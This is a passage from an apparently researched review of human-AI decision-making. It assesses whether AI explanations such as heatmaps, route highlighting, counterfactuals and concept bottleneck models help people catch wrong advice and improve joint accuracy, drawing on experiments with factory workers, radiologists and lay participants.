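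The benchmark also depends on a list of the signals people use, and the 100-decision example shows how easily the list can be incomplete. People without explanations accepted advice in 16 of the 38 disagreements. If the two answers were all they had to go on, the best expected score at that rate would be

56 + 16 × (24 ÷ 38) + 22 × (14 ÷ 38) ≈ 74.2

They scored 78, so they must have noticed something in the cases. The benchmark of 86 leaves out what they noticed, so it is not a true ceiling. It also limits the ideal decision-maker to choosing between the person's answer and the AI's, so she can't correct any of the 6 cases that both get wrong. Researchers can use people's recorded decisions to stand in for their private information, but a decision may not reflect everything a person noticed.

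The assumption that the decision-maker knows the distribution is the hardest to defend as a standard for people. Participants usually don't know how often the AI errs, or on what kind of case. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can blame a loss on biased judgement only if they gave participants enough information to work out the best decision. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find bias, only 10 gave participants that information in at least one condition. A large discrimination loss may therefore reflect what the experimenter left out of the instructions. The benchmark still measures how much decisions could improve, but falling short of it doesn't show that people reasoned badly.

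Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, examine what a perfectly rational person can achieve without knowing how good the AI is. In their model, the person makes a numerical estimate and wants a rule for using the AI that is sure to beat their own estimate on average. Let δ be the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth, γ the highest plausible covariance between the AI's errors and the person's, and n the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise. A rule that gives the AI's prediction positive weight can guarantee an improvement only if

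γ < δ × n

If the AI tends to err in the opposite direction from the person, γ is negative and any reliably informative AI meets the condition. If they tend to err in the same direction, the AI has to be better or the person worse before using it is safe. Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of language models and found their errors were positively correlated. Asking the models to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

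## Do explanations raise joint accuracy across studies?

Literature reviews largely agree that people who see AI advice with an explanation decide better than people without AI, but on average no better than people who see the advice alone. Individual results vary widely. In one factory, an explanation removed most of people's errors, while in other experiments explanations changed nothing or made decisions worse.

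### What the reviews compare

A *meta-analysis* converts the results of many experiments to a common scale and averages them. The meaning of the average depends on the comparison group. In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues published a meta-analysis of explainable AI that covered many kinds of data and explanation. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reports that, in this meta-analysis, people given AI advice with explanations performed better than unaided people, but not better than people given AI advice without explanations.

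Ferrario and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). In those studies, people with AI help usually outperformed people alone, but on average they did not outperform whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Both comparisons measure the effect of AI help, whether or not it includes an explanation, so they don't show what the explanation itself adds.

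Two other reviews from 2023 reached similar conclusions to Schemmer's. Müller reports that Fok and Weld found no evidence of explanations improving human performance, and that Kandul and colleagues found they rarely did. These reviews probably cover many of the same experiments, so they are not independent confirmations. They also contain little evidence about images, as the reviews by Schemmer and by Fok and Weld each included only two or three studies of image classification.

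### Heatmaps in 68 studies

Müller's own review fills that gap. It covers 68 user studies from 52 publications between 2016 and early 2024. All the studies tested heatmaps (saliency maps) computed from real neural networks that process images. Of these, 47 compared people who saw heatmaps with people who had no explanation. The published percentages correspond to 26 studies reporting a benefit, 33 reporting no effect and 14 reporting harm. These total more than 47 because one study can report several outcomes, such as a benefit on some images and harm on others.

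Müller did not calculate an average effect and warns against reading much into the percentages. Counting studies gives a tiny gain the same weight as a large one, and a finding of no effect among a dozen people the same weight as one among a thousand. Only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance.

The count also mixes different tasks. In more than half of the studies, people judged the AI, for example by predicting its output or checking whether it relied on an irrelevant feature of the photographs. Heatmaps helped most consistently with finding such faults. Convincing benefits were rare when people had to classify the images themselves, which is the task that matters for joint accuracy. Heatmaps did not help people match everyday objects to labels or estimate the age of a face, and they did not make experts more accurate at recognizing mines in sonar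 images. They usually did not help doctors read medical images either.

Some of the apparent successes came from weak comparisons. In one study, people chose among four answers labelled only "class 1", "class 2" and so on, which they could tell apart only by the heatmap shown with each. The researchers compared people's scores with random guessing. Beating chance under those conditions doesn't show that a heatmap would add anything to ordinary advice.

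Selective publication could have inflated the number of benefits. In about half of the publications, the user study was added to a paper about a new technical method, and people who invent a method have a reason to leave out a test that it failed. Ordinary heatmaps did worse than an extended version or a different kind of explanation in 76% of the 25 studies that made such a comparison. The alternatives may be better, but selective reporting would produce the same pattern. In papers mainly about human behaviour, a surprising failure may be easier to publish than an expected success, which would reduce the number of reported benefits. Müller's public data table records the role and outcome of each user study, so readers could check whether the two kinds of paper report different results.

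Two uses of heatmaps showed promise. People who saw heatmaps as feedback while learning to tell similar categories apart were more accurate in a later test. In a chess study, one kind of heatmap helped experienced players choose moves, but two other kinds, which highlighted too few or too many positions, made them play worse. Müller argues that a heatmap shows where something is, so it helps only when the difficulty is knowing where to look. Someone guessing a person's age, for example, can already see the wrinkles and needs to know how many years they represent.

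If this is right, heatmaps should help people search for small targets, such as a fault in a product. Older research on visual inspection found that correct highlighting consistently improves such searches. But Müller had to leave out the heatmap studies of these searches because their designs didn't separate the benefit of the heatmap from the benefit of having AI help at all.

### A large gain in a factory

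*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which appeared a few months after Müller's search, describes an experiment that separates those benefits. In the summer of 2021, 48 employees of a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had defects, such as a missing component. The workers had 35 minutes, about ten seconds per board, and could compare each photograph with a picture of a faultless board.

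The AI was an anomaly detector trained on 200 separate photographs of faultless boards. It gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect, but not how accurate the AI was. One randomly chosen group saw only the score, while the other also saw a heatmap of where the board seemed to depart from normal.

In early 2024 the researchers ran a similar experiment online with 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Seven of the X-rays showed at least one lesion. This AI was an image classifier, and a heatmap marked the regions that contributed most to the classifier's score.

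| | Score only | Score with heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Circuit boards** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| **Chest X-rays** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| X-rays with lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
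| Right advice followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | |
| Wrong advice overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | |

In the factory, the median error rate fell about five-fold, and the average fell about three-fold, from 11.4% to 3.7%. The published standard error implies a range of 3 to 12 percentage points for the true gain in balanced accuracy, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.001). The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which limits their freedom to choose a favourable analysis later. Workers with heatmaps took no longer per board than the others.

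Neither experiment included people working without AI, so it is unknown how accurate the workers and radiologists would have been alone, whether the bare score helped them, or whether the combination achieved complementarity.

### Why the factory result differs from the nulls

The rates in the table imply that the AI was wrong on only five of the 200 boards. Compared with workers who saw only the score, workers with heatmaps each followed correct advice on about ten more boards and caught, on average, about half an error more, so nearly all of the improvement came from accepting correct advice. The heatmaps did not simply make workers more obedient, since they would then have caught fewer of the AI's errors.

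Siemens workers who saw only the AI's score were much less accurate than the AI, so they had a lot to gain from using its advice better. In Bansal and colleagues' review-reading tasks, people who saw the AI's advice and a confidence score already did better than the AI, which left less for an explanation to add. The Siemens workers also had to interpret a number without knowing how reliable it was. Telling them that the AI was right on 97.5% of the boards, or replacing the score with a plain "reject", might have produced part of the gain that came with explanations, but no group in the experiment tested this.

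Senoner and colleagues emphasize that their participants were experts doing a realistic job, whereas most earlier experiments used lay people or simplified tasks. Their follow-up suggests that expertise was not the main reason for the gain. When they gave the circuit-board task to crowd workers, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as the 7.7 points among factory staff.

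The task seems a better explanation. A missing component is hard to spot in a few seconds but easy to confirm once something points to it, especially beside a picture of a complete board. Highlighted words in a book review don't make it as easy to confirm whether the review is positive. The factory result also fits Müller's account of when heatmaps should help, although it comes from only one experiment at one site.

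The radiologists' gain of 4.7 points came from fewer false alarms, with a drop of about four among the 43 X-rays without lesions. Heatmaps did not change the share of X-rays with lesions that they caught. With heatmaps, the radiologists also overruled the AI less often when it was wrong, but the AI made only five errors, so the difference is about a third of an X-ray per person. By contrast, in an earlier study of doctors in Müller's review, heatmaps improved accuracy when a disease was present but led doctors to diagnose it in healthy patients. So even within medical imaging, it is hard to predict which kind of error a heatmap will reduce.

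Radiologists with heatmaps had slightly higher balanced accuracy than the AI, but they classified about 79% of X-rays correctly, compared with the AI's 90%. They missed far fewer lesions than the AI but raised many more false alarms, a sensible trade-off if a missed cancer does more harm than an extra scan.

### Other professionals

In a randomized study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues had hospital clinicians diagnose patients from written cases with an AI's help. According to Senoner and colleagues, explanations raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points over advice alone. The clinicians also saw output, with explanations, from an AI that the researchers had made systematically biased. Senoner and colleagues suggest that this may have lowered the clinicians' trust and made the effect smaller than the one in their own study. If so, part of the benefit of explanations comes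 from trust, and that part helps only when the AI deserves it. A hospital can't assume that its AI has no such bias, so a test that includes a biased AI is informative about ordinary use.

The comparison below adds the skin cancer study by Chanda and colleagues and the fraud study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues to these results. It shows how trained people did with explained advice and with advice alone.

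| Study | People and task | Change in accuracy from adding explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues | 48 factory workers, circuit boards | +7.7 points |
| Senoner and colleagues | 113 radiologists, chest X-rays | +4.7 points |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | 76 dermatologists, melanoma | +2.8 points |
| Jabbour and colleagues, 2023 | Hospital clinicians, diagnosis | +1.5 points |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | 116 clinicians, melanoma | +0.9 points, could easily be chance |
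| Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, 2026 | 37 analysts, mainly fraud | No reliable change |

Averaging the rows would be misleading because the list is not a systematic sample and the studies measure accuracy differently. Still, none of the four medical estimates is negative, and three are below three points. A hospital deciding whether to add explanations to its AI should probably expect a gain closer to those three than to the gain in the factory study.

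### Loans and job applicants

The newest experiments with lay people mostly use tables of facts instead of images. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared four kinds of explanation with each other, with advice alone and with no AI. After a practice round, 288 people, most with little experience of lending, each accepted or rejected eight loan applications online. The AI was a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. Everyone who received its advice also saw its confidence in that answer and its 83% accuracy in testing, though it was right on only five of the eight applications.

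Of the four groups with explanations, one saw the three most similar past applications, one saw a chart of how much each fact had affected the AI's answer, and one saw an if-then rule. The fourth saw *counterfactual* explanations, which are altered versions of the application for which the AI's answer would change. Pairwise comparisons showed no significant difference in accuracy between any of the six groups. The chart did not give the highest accuracy, although Cau and Spano had expected it to.

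That null result is weak evidence that explanations make no difference. Each group had about 48 people, who each made eight decisions. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that, with the strict significance threshold Cau and Spano set, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 13 percentage points. It could easily have missed a gain as large as the one at Siemens. Bansal and colleagues' null result on beer reviews was far more precise.

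The abstract nevertheless attributes higher overall accuracy to counterfactual explanations. The effect (p = 0.015) missed the threshold of 0.01, and the baseline appears to be the group without AI, so the comparison would not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. An unplanned analysis is more interesting. If its coefficients have their usual meaning, counterfactuals helped almost entirely when the AI was wrong and made next to no difference when it was right. Most explanations tested in other studies have done the opposite. People also rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than the chart. Cau and Spano cite a 2025 experiment by Chae and colleagues that likewise found better performance but lower satisfaction with counterfactuals. A larger experiment designed around this comparison would be worth running.

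*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025), a second paper by the same researchers, combines participants from the loan experiment with others from an earlier one on screening job applicants, so its "confirmatory analysis" of 242 people is not a replication. The AI in the hiring task was also built from decision trees and was about 78.5% accurate in testing. The earlier hiring experiment found no significant difference between types of explanation in how often people accepted wrong advice.

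The reanalysis compares explanations of a single case, such as the chart, with rules or summaries of how the model works in general. When the AI was right, people given case-specific explanations were more accurate (p = 0.030). The published coefficients imply an accuracy of about 59% with case-specific explanations and 49% with general ones when the AI's confidence was low, and 81% and 73% when it was high. But when the AI is right, being accurate just means following its advice, so the gain could reflect greater willingness to follow the AI, with no improvement in judgement.

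Testing whether explanations affect how often people copy the AI's errors requires cases where the AI was wrong, and the analysis covers only 133 such decisions, all with low AI confidence. When given case-specific explanations, people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking seemed to copy fewer errors, while people who do enjoy it seemed to copy more (p = 0.041). With so few decisions, this reversal needs to be tested in a new experiment before anyone designs a system around it. No one in the reanalysis saw the AI's advice without an explanation, so the results can help in choosing between two explanations but cannot establish that either is better than none.

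### Two opposite effects on the same decision

An experiment from June 2026 suggests one way an explanation can affect people a good deal without changing joint accuracy much. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices online with AI support, and varied whether participants saw which features had counted towards the AI's answer. The researchers separated *positive consultations*, in which the person switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, from *negative consultations*, in which the person gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

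People who found the AI more transparent made fewer negative consultations. But they also tended to trust the AI's competence more and to feel more strongly that it was responsible for the outcome, and both of these were associated with more negative consultations. An explanation could therefore help people avoid some of the AI's errors but make them more likely to accept others. The researchers found no comparable effects on positive consultations.

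The evidence for why this happens is weaker than a randomized experiment normally provides, because participants were randomly assigned to see explanations but not to trust the AI or hold it responsible. People who trust an AI more may differ in other ways, such as in how sure they are of their own price estimates, and that alone could make them more likely to abandon a right answer. Separating these possibilities would take an experiment that changes trust or responsibility directly, for example by telling some participants that they will have to justify each decision.

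## Why do explanations often fail to expose wrong advice?

An explanation that exposed the AI's errors would lower overreliance without raising underreliance, but few experiments have found one that does. On the LSAT questions, explanations did not significantly reduce discrimination loss, the performance lost by accepting advice on the wrong cases. Researchers have proposed five reasons why explanations often fail to expose errors.

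| Account | Why people miss the AI's error | What should happen if the account is right |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | The explanation gives them no way to check the answer | People catch errors when the explanation contains a check, whatever form it takes |
| Effort | Checking takes more work than it seems worth | Overreliance falls when checking gets easier or mistakes cost more |
| Persuasion | The presence of reasons makes the AI look competent | People accept more advice, right or wrong, whatever the reasons are |
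| Missing knowledge | They know too little to judge the reasons | Expertise or background information helps them catch errors |
| Faulty explanations | Wrong advice can come with a good-looking reason, and right advice with a bad one | People react to the quality of the reason and misjudge the advice |

### Checking an answer without solving the problem

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them check the AI's answer. Suppose an AI is asked whether a large maze has a route from the entrance to the exit, and it answers yes and draws the route. Anyone can follow the line, and if it never crosses a wall, the answer is right. Without the line, a person has to solve the maze, take the answer on faith or ignore it. Many problems in computer science are like this, with solutions that are slow to find but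 quick to check.

Suppose an AI has to say whether a film review is positive. The review first praises the special effects, then criticizes the weak characters and concludes that the film was terrible. The AI answers "positive" and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are positive, and the AI may well have used them, but only someone who reads the rest of the review will discover that the answer is wrong. Fok and Weld call such an explanation "plausible but wrong".

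Highlighting can work well for other questions. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the AI highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopaedia, those words are enough to confirm the answer. So the type of explanation, such as highlights, examples or rules, doesn't determine whether people can check an answer.

Even in the maze example, a route can confirm a correct answer but can't prove an answer wrong. If the AI's route crosses a wall, its reasoning failed, but another route may exist, so the person still has to search for one. A small change to the question can also remove the benefit. If a maze has three exits and the task is to find the nearest, a route to one exit doesn't show how far away the other two are. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest route to each exit would help, though a reader would still have to trust that each route was the shortest.

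By this account, faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. A mathematician may guess a result and then construct a proof, which others can check even though it is not a faithful record of how she found the result. Conversely, a list of every weight in a large linear model is perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to check one prediction.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people check the answer in five of them, and people with AI help achieved complementarity in all five. Only three of the other 24 results showed complementarity, and in each case people achieved it with advice and a confidence score alone. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld classified the results themselves and already knew the outcomes. In many of the failures, the AI was also much more accurate than the people,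 which makes complementarity hard to achieve. The later experiment with circuit boards, where workers could confirm a defect by looking, is better evidence because it was not in the table.

Being able to check an AI's answer doesn't guarantee a good decision. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right on only 10% of images but whose explanations let people always tell whether it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% with its help, and someone who is right 50% of the time would reach 55%. Both would reject all the wrong advice but then have to find the answer themselves. For some questions, no explanation can let people check the answer. Nobody can confirm today whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, and many of the experiments that found no benefit used predictions of this kind.

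### The price of checking

A person may be able to check an AI's answer and still decide not to. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats overreliance as a choice to save effort. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the answer much less work than solving the problem, and if a right answer is worth the effort of checking.

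They tested this in five online experiments with 731 people. Each maze measured 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares and had four possible exits, only one of which led out. A simulated AI recommended the right exit 80% of the time, and when it was wrong, its route passed through a wall. Some participants saw only the recommended exit, while others also saw the route, either as a highlighted line or as written directions ("left, left, up, right…").

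| Comparison | Overreliance |
|---|---|
| Highlighted route against advice only, small and medium mazes | No clear difference |
| Highlighted route against advice only, large mazes | Lower with the route |
| Written directions against highlighted route, medium and large mazes | Higher with written directions |
| Written directions against advice only, all sizes | No clear difference |
| Bonus of 50 cents against 1 cent per correct answer, large mazes | Lower with the larger bonus |

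In large mazes, highlighting the route substantially reduced how often people accepted a wrong exit. If the published coefficients are log-odds, as their size suggests, the odds of accepting one were nearly six times as high without the highlighted route. The effect appeared again in the experiment on bonuses. In medium mazes, the route may also have helped a little, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

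Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured how much people valued the explanations by having 76 participants choose repeatedly between working with the advice alone for 100 credits and working with an explanation for fewer. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find the amount at which the two options seemed equally good. Participants gave up more credits for explanations that saved them more work. They gave up about 17 more for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

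In one version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. This shows that people will reject advice they know to be wrong. The color change isn't a practical remedy, because an AI that could detect the wall would not have recommended the exit.

The maze experiments are the strongest evidence because the researchers directly varied how much effort checking took and registered most of their hypotheses in advance. But a highlighted route contains everything needed to check the answer, unlike most heatmaps. Vasconcelos and colleagues also use effort to explain the results of Bansal and colleagues, suggesting that the reviews were too easy to need an explanation and that the LSAT explanations were too hard to follow. They may be right, but they proposed this after the fact and did not measure the effort those tasks took. Unless researchers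 measure effort beforehand, they can explain almost any null result this way.

### Reasons as a sign of competence

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people rarely evaluate each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, which improves when they see it give reasons. If so, people would accept more advice even when the reasons are worthless. The gain from random highlighting on the fake hotel reviews fits this account.

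The written directions in the maze experiments are evidence against this account. They gave a reason for the advice but were laborious to follow. If the mere presence of a reason persuaded people, those who saw the directions should have accepted more wrong exits than those who saw only the advice, and they did not. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and they had deliberately removed features that might build trust. They called the recommendations "suggestions", and participants had already seen the AI make mistakes during practice. Reasons might be more persuasive when an AI has a reputation and its users haven't seen it fail.

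Relying on a general impression can also be sensible when the AI is nearly always right. Fok and Weld therefore propose calling reliance appropriate when a person follows whichever they can expect to do better, themselves or the AI. But someone who decides only by past accuracy will make the same choice in every case, so past accuracy alone can't help them catch an individual error.

### Making people think first

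If people miss errors because they don't study the explanation, a design that makes them think about it should help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos borrowed *cognitive forcing* from medicine, where checklists and enforced pauses interrupt a doctor's quick judgement. In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from about ten options, and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

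Two simple designs showed the AI's recommendation and explanation immediately, and one of them also showed a confidence score when the AI was unsure. Three forcing designs made participants click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer before seeing the recommendation and explanation. Another group had no AI.

| | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
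| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Rated complexity (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

When the AI was wrong, people with the simple designs found the right ingredient far less often than people with no AI. Participants could have noticed the error by comparing the photograph with the on-screen list of ingredients the AI had recognized, because whenever the AI was wrong, the list omitted the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy, which suggests that inattention was part of the problem.

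They did not improve overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the figures in the table imply that accuracy where it was right fell from roughly 72% to 67%. Forcing people to think apparently made them reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos describe a broader trade-off in which people like and trust the most effective designs least, but the differences in trust and willingness to use the system again could have been due to chance. Participants who trusted the AI more did worse on the meals it got wrong, though this could just mean that trusting people check less.

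The researchers also compared people with a high and a low *need for cognition*, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among those high in it, forcing reduced agreement with the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 77% to 57%. Among those low in it, agreement fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. Both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only the high group became significantly better at choosing both the ingredient and its replacement (from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% in the low group). The researchers warn that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. Their concern is reasonable, but a significant result in only one group doesn't establish that forcing affects the groups differently. The high group, which benefited most, also liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones, while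 the low group rated them about equally.

No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether forcing made people use the explanation or only made them less hasty in accepting the advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to change the decision, for example when the AI is unsure.

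### Reasons that people can't judge

Extra thought does little to help people who can't judge the AI's reasons. An AI might justify a diagnosis of prostate cancer by pointing to "cribriform and fused glands" in a tissue sample, which means nothing to most people. He, Balayn and colleagues (2024) tried to fill such gaps with analogies in *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*. Their version of the explanation adds that these glands are definitely a sign of cancer, and that spotting them is like recognizing a unicorn by its horn. Readers still don't know what the glands are, but they learn how strongly the glands point to the diagnosis.

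A study by He and colleagues tested analogies in explanations with 280 people without medical expertise, who judged whether images showed skin cancer with the help of an imperfect AI. Five groups saw different kinds of explanation. The analogies did not significantly improve appropriate reliance, and may have made it worse when participants had to request them. A version without the analogy, which only stated what the medical feature indicated, reduced underreliance the most but increased overreliance.

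He and colleagues conclude that a lack of knowledge can stop people from understanding such explanations. Their results also show that understanding an explanation isn't enough to catch errors. Someone who reads that a feature is a sign of cancer can follow the AI's reasoning but may still be unable to tell whether the feature is in the image. The statement may also have persuaded people to accept more advice because it sounded confident, whether or not it taught them anything.

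Knowing when an AI tends to fail may be more useful than an explanation. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers, who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it is unreliable there. They recognize the situation, so they don't need an explanation from the camera.

### Good reasons for wrong answers

All of this assumes that the explanation fits the advice, which a real explanation method can't guarantee. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the explanation doesn't fit. They had 136 people, most of whom knew something about birds, identify the birds in 12 photographs each, first alone and then with an AI's advice and an explanation. Some participants saw the three training photographs that the AI treated as most similar to the one they were identifying. The others saw sentences from the system by Hendricks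 and colleagues.

The researchers counted an explanation as correct if it fitted the species the AI had named, even when the AI had named the wrong one. Each participant saw three photographs for each of the four combinations of right or wrong advice and correct or incorrect explanation. In one case, the AI correctly identified a Nashville warbler, but the similar photographs showed three other species.

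The clearest result comes from the 83 participants whom the researchers classed as experts after a short quiz. Among those who saw similar photographs as explanations, relative self-reliance (how often people kept a right answer against wrong advice) was 0.57 with incorrect explanations and 0.29 with correct ones. Three matching photographs of the wrong species apparently made the AI's mistake convincing, even to people who had already identified the bird.

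Across the whole study, incorrect explanations made people who had first answered wrongly less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was correct. Fok and Weld call this problem "right for the wrong reason". Someone who rejects the advice because of its bad reason misses a correct answer, and someone who only becomes suspicious has to solve the problem from scratch.

Whether the explanation was correct made much less difference when it was a written sentence. An incorrect sentence might describe a cerulean warbler as having a grey head, which is easier to overlook than a photograph of a different bird. Non-experts' self-reliance also hardly depended on the explanation's correctness, perhaps because they didn't know the birds well enough to notice a mismatch.

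Spitzer and colleagues found no significant direct effect of correct explanations on final accuracy. This is unsurprising because, in their design, good and bad explanations were equally common with right and wrong advice. People therefore couldn't use the quality of an explanation to judge the advice, and those who reacted to it would decide better on some photographs and worse on others. The same reaction would help if a real system's explanations tend to be worse when its advice is wrong.

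The study also had no advice-only group, so it can't show whether matching photographs made experts more gullible or mismatched ones made them more sceptical. Some incorrect explanations of wrong advice showed the true species. In one, the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler and displayed three Tennessee warblers. An expert may have kept the right answer because the photographs confirmed it. The researchers tested 18 hypotheses and accepted p-values up to 0.1, so their weaker results need replication, although the p-value for the difference in experts' self-reliance was well below that threshold (p < 0.001).

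### Where the accounts conflict

Most of these accounts are compatible because they concern different conditions for catching an error. The explanation has to contain a usable check, and the person has to know enough to apply it and think it worth doing. Psychologists whose work Fok and Weld cite found similar conditions in groups solving problems together. A member with the right answer could convince the others only if they had enough information and knowledge to recognize it as right, and if that member had the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

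The effort and persuasion accounts lead to different predictions about an explanation that people don't examine. If only effort matters, such an explanation should make no difference, as with the written directions in the mazes. If its mere presence is persuasive, people should accept more advice, as they seem to have done with random highlighting on the hotel reviews. Recent evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Matschak and colleagues found a link between trust in the AI's competence and giving up right answers, which fits persuasion but is only a correlation. The bird experiment counts against the idea that all explanations are equally persuasive, because experts responded very differently to matching and mismatched photographs.

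In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, people found counterfactual explanations harder to understand than a chart, yet the counterfactuals seemed to help mainly when the AI was wrong. This result fits poorly with a simple version of the effort account. The counterfactuals may have helped because they show what would change the answer, which may be worth the extra work.

No single remedy has worked reliably. In their review of experiments on appropriate reliance, Raees and Papangelis counted seven in which an intervention improved it, five in which the intervention did harm and six with no explicit effect. The interventions were of several kinds, so we can't identify a cause from the count. A more direct test of persuasion would repeat the maze comparison on a task like the hotel reviews, where people can't easily check the answer. One group would get reasons too laborious to follow, and another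 would get no reasons.

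## How have concept-based explanations been assessed?

A *concept-based explanation* accounts for an AI's answer using attributes that people can name. If the AI identifies a species from a photograph, for example, the explanation might be "striped chest", which anyone can check against the image. The answer may be wrong if the chest has no stripes, though finding stripes doesn't prove it right. A heatmap over the chest shows only that this region influenced the answer. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in their review, *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, that knowing which part of an image a network used may not tell people what it detected there.

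Researchers produce concept-based explanations either by looking for concepts in a trained model or by building a model that has to use them.

### Concepts fitted to a finished model

A *concept activation vector* represents a concept as a direction in the space of a network's internal values. To get the direction for "striped", a researcher records those values for photographs with and without stripes and finds the direction that best separates the two groups. The TCAV method then measures how much the model's score for an answer such as "zebra" changes with a small step in that direction.

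Another approach approximates the network's outputs with a weighted sum of concepts, without using its internal values. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example for the answer "bedroom" with 37 terms, starting with +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table and +1.3 for sky.

Both approaches need a collection of photographs with labelled concepts, and the choice of collection can change the explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier using two collections. The main concepts for an ice hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one collection, but plaything and road with the other. The concept activation vectors from the two collections also pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction.

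The researchers also found that concepts are often harder for a network to learn than the answers they supposedly explain. For example, toilets, showers and bathtubs were harder to recognize than bathrooms, which casts doubt on the idea that the classifier identifies a bathroom by first finding a toilet.

### Models that have to use the concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design that avoids some of this guesswork. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. The first, g, turns the input x into a list of concept values, and the second, f, computes the answer from that list alone:

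c = g(x)

y = f(c)

Since f never receives the photograph, the concept values shown to the user are the ones that produced the answer.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, use a model that tells Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows using six concepts. In their example, the model fails to detect a bird's striped chest. The table shows how a correction works, using three of the concepts and invented weights. A positive total means "Savannah sparrow" and a negative total means "Le Conte's sparrow".

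| Concept | Weight | Value detected | Value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | +2 | 0 | 1 |
| White throat | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | −1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **−0.5 (Le Conte's)** | **+1.5 (Savannah)** |

Changing a value in this way is a *concept intervention*. The user has to see the stripes but doesn't have to know which sparrow has them. The user can also change a correct value to find out how much the model's answer depends on it. This shows how the model behaves but doesn't establish causes in the world. Koh and colleagues point out that swelling may help a model grade arthritis even if swelling doesn't cause the disease.

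Koh and colleagues built concept bottleneck models (CBMs) that identify 200 bird species from 112 concepts, and others that grade arthritis in knee x-rays from 10 concepts. The best bird CBM misidentified 19.9% of photographs, while an ordinary network misidentified 17.5%. The x-ray CBMs were about as accurate as an ordinary network or slightly more accurate. The bird CBMs got about 3% of concept values wrong, compared with 9% when the researchers tried to read the same concepts from the ordinary network after training.

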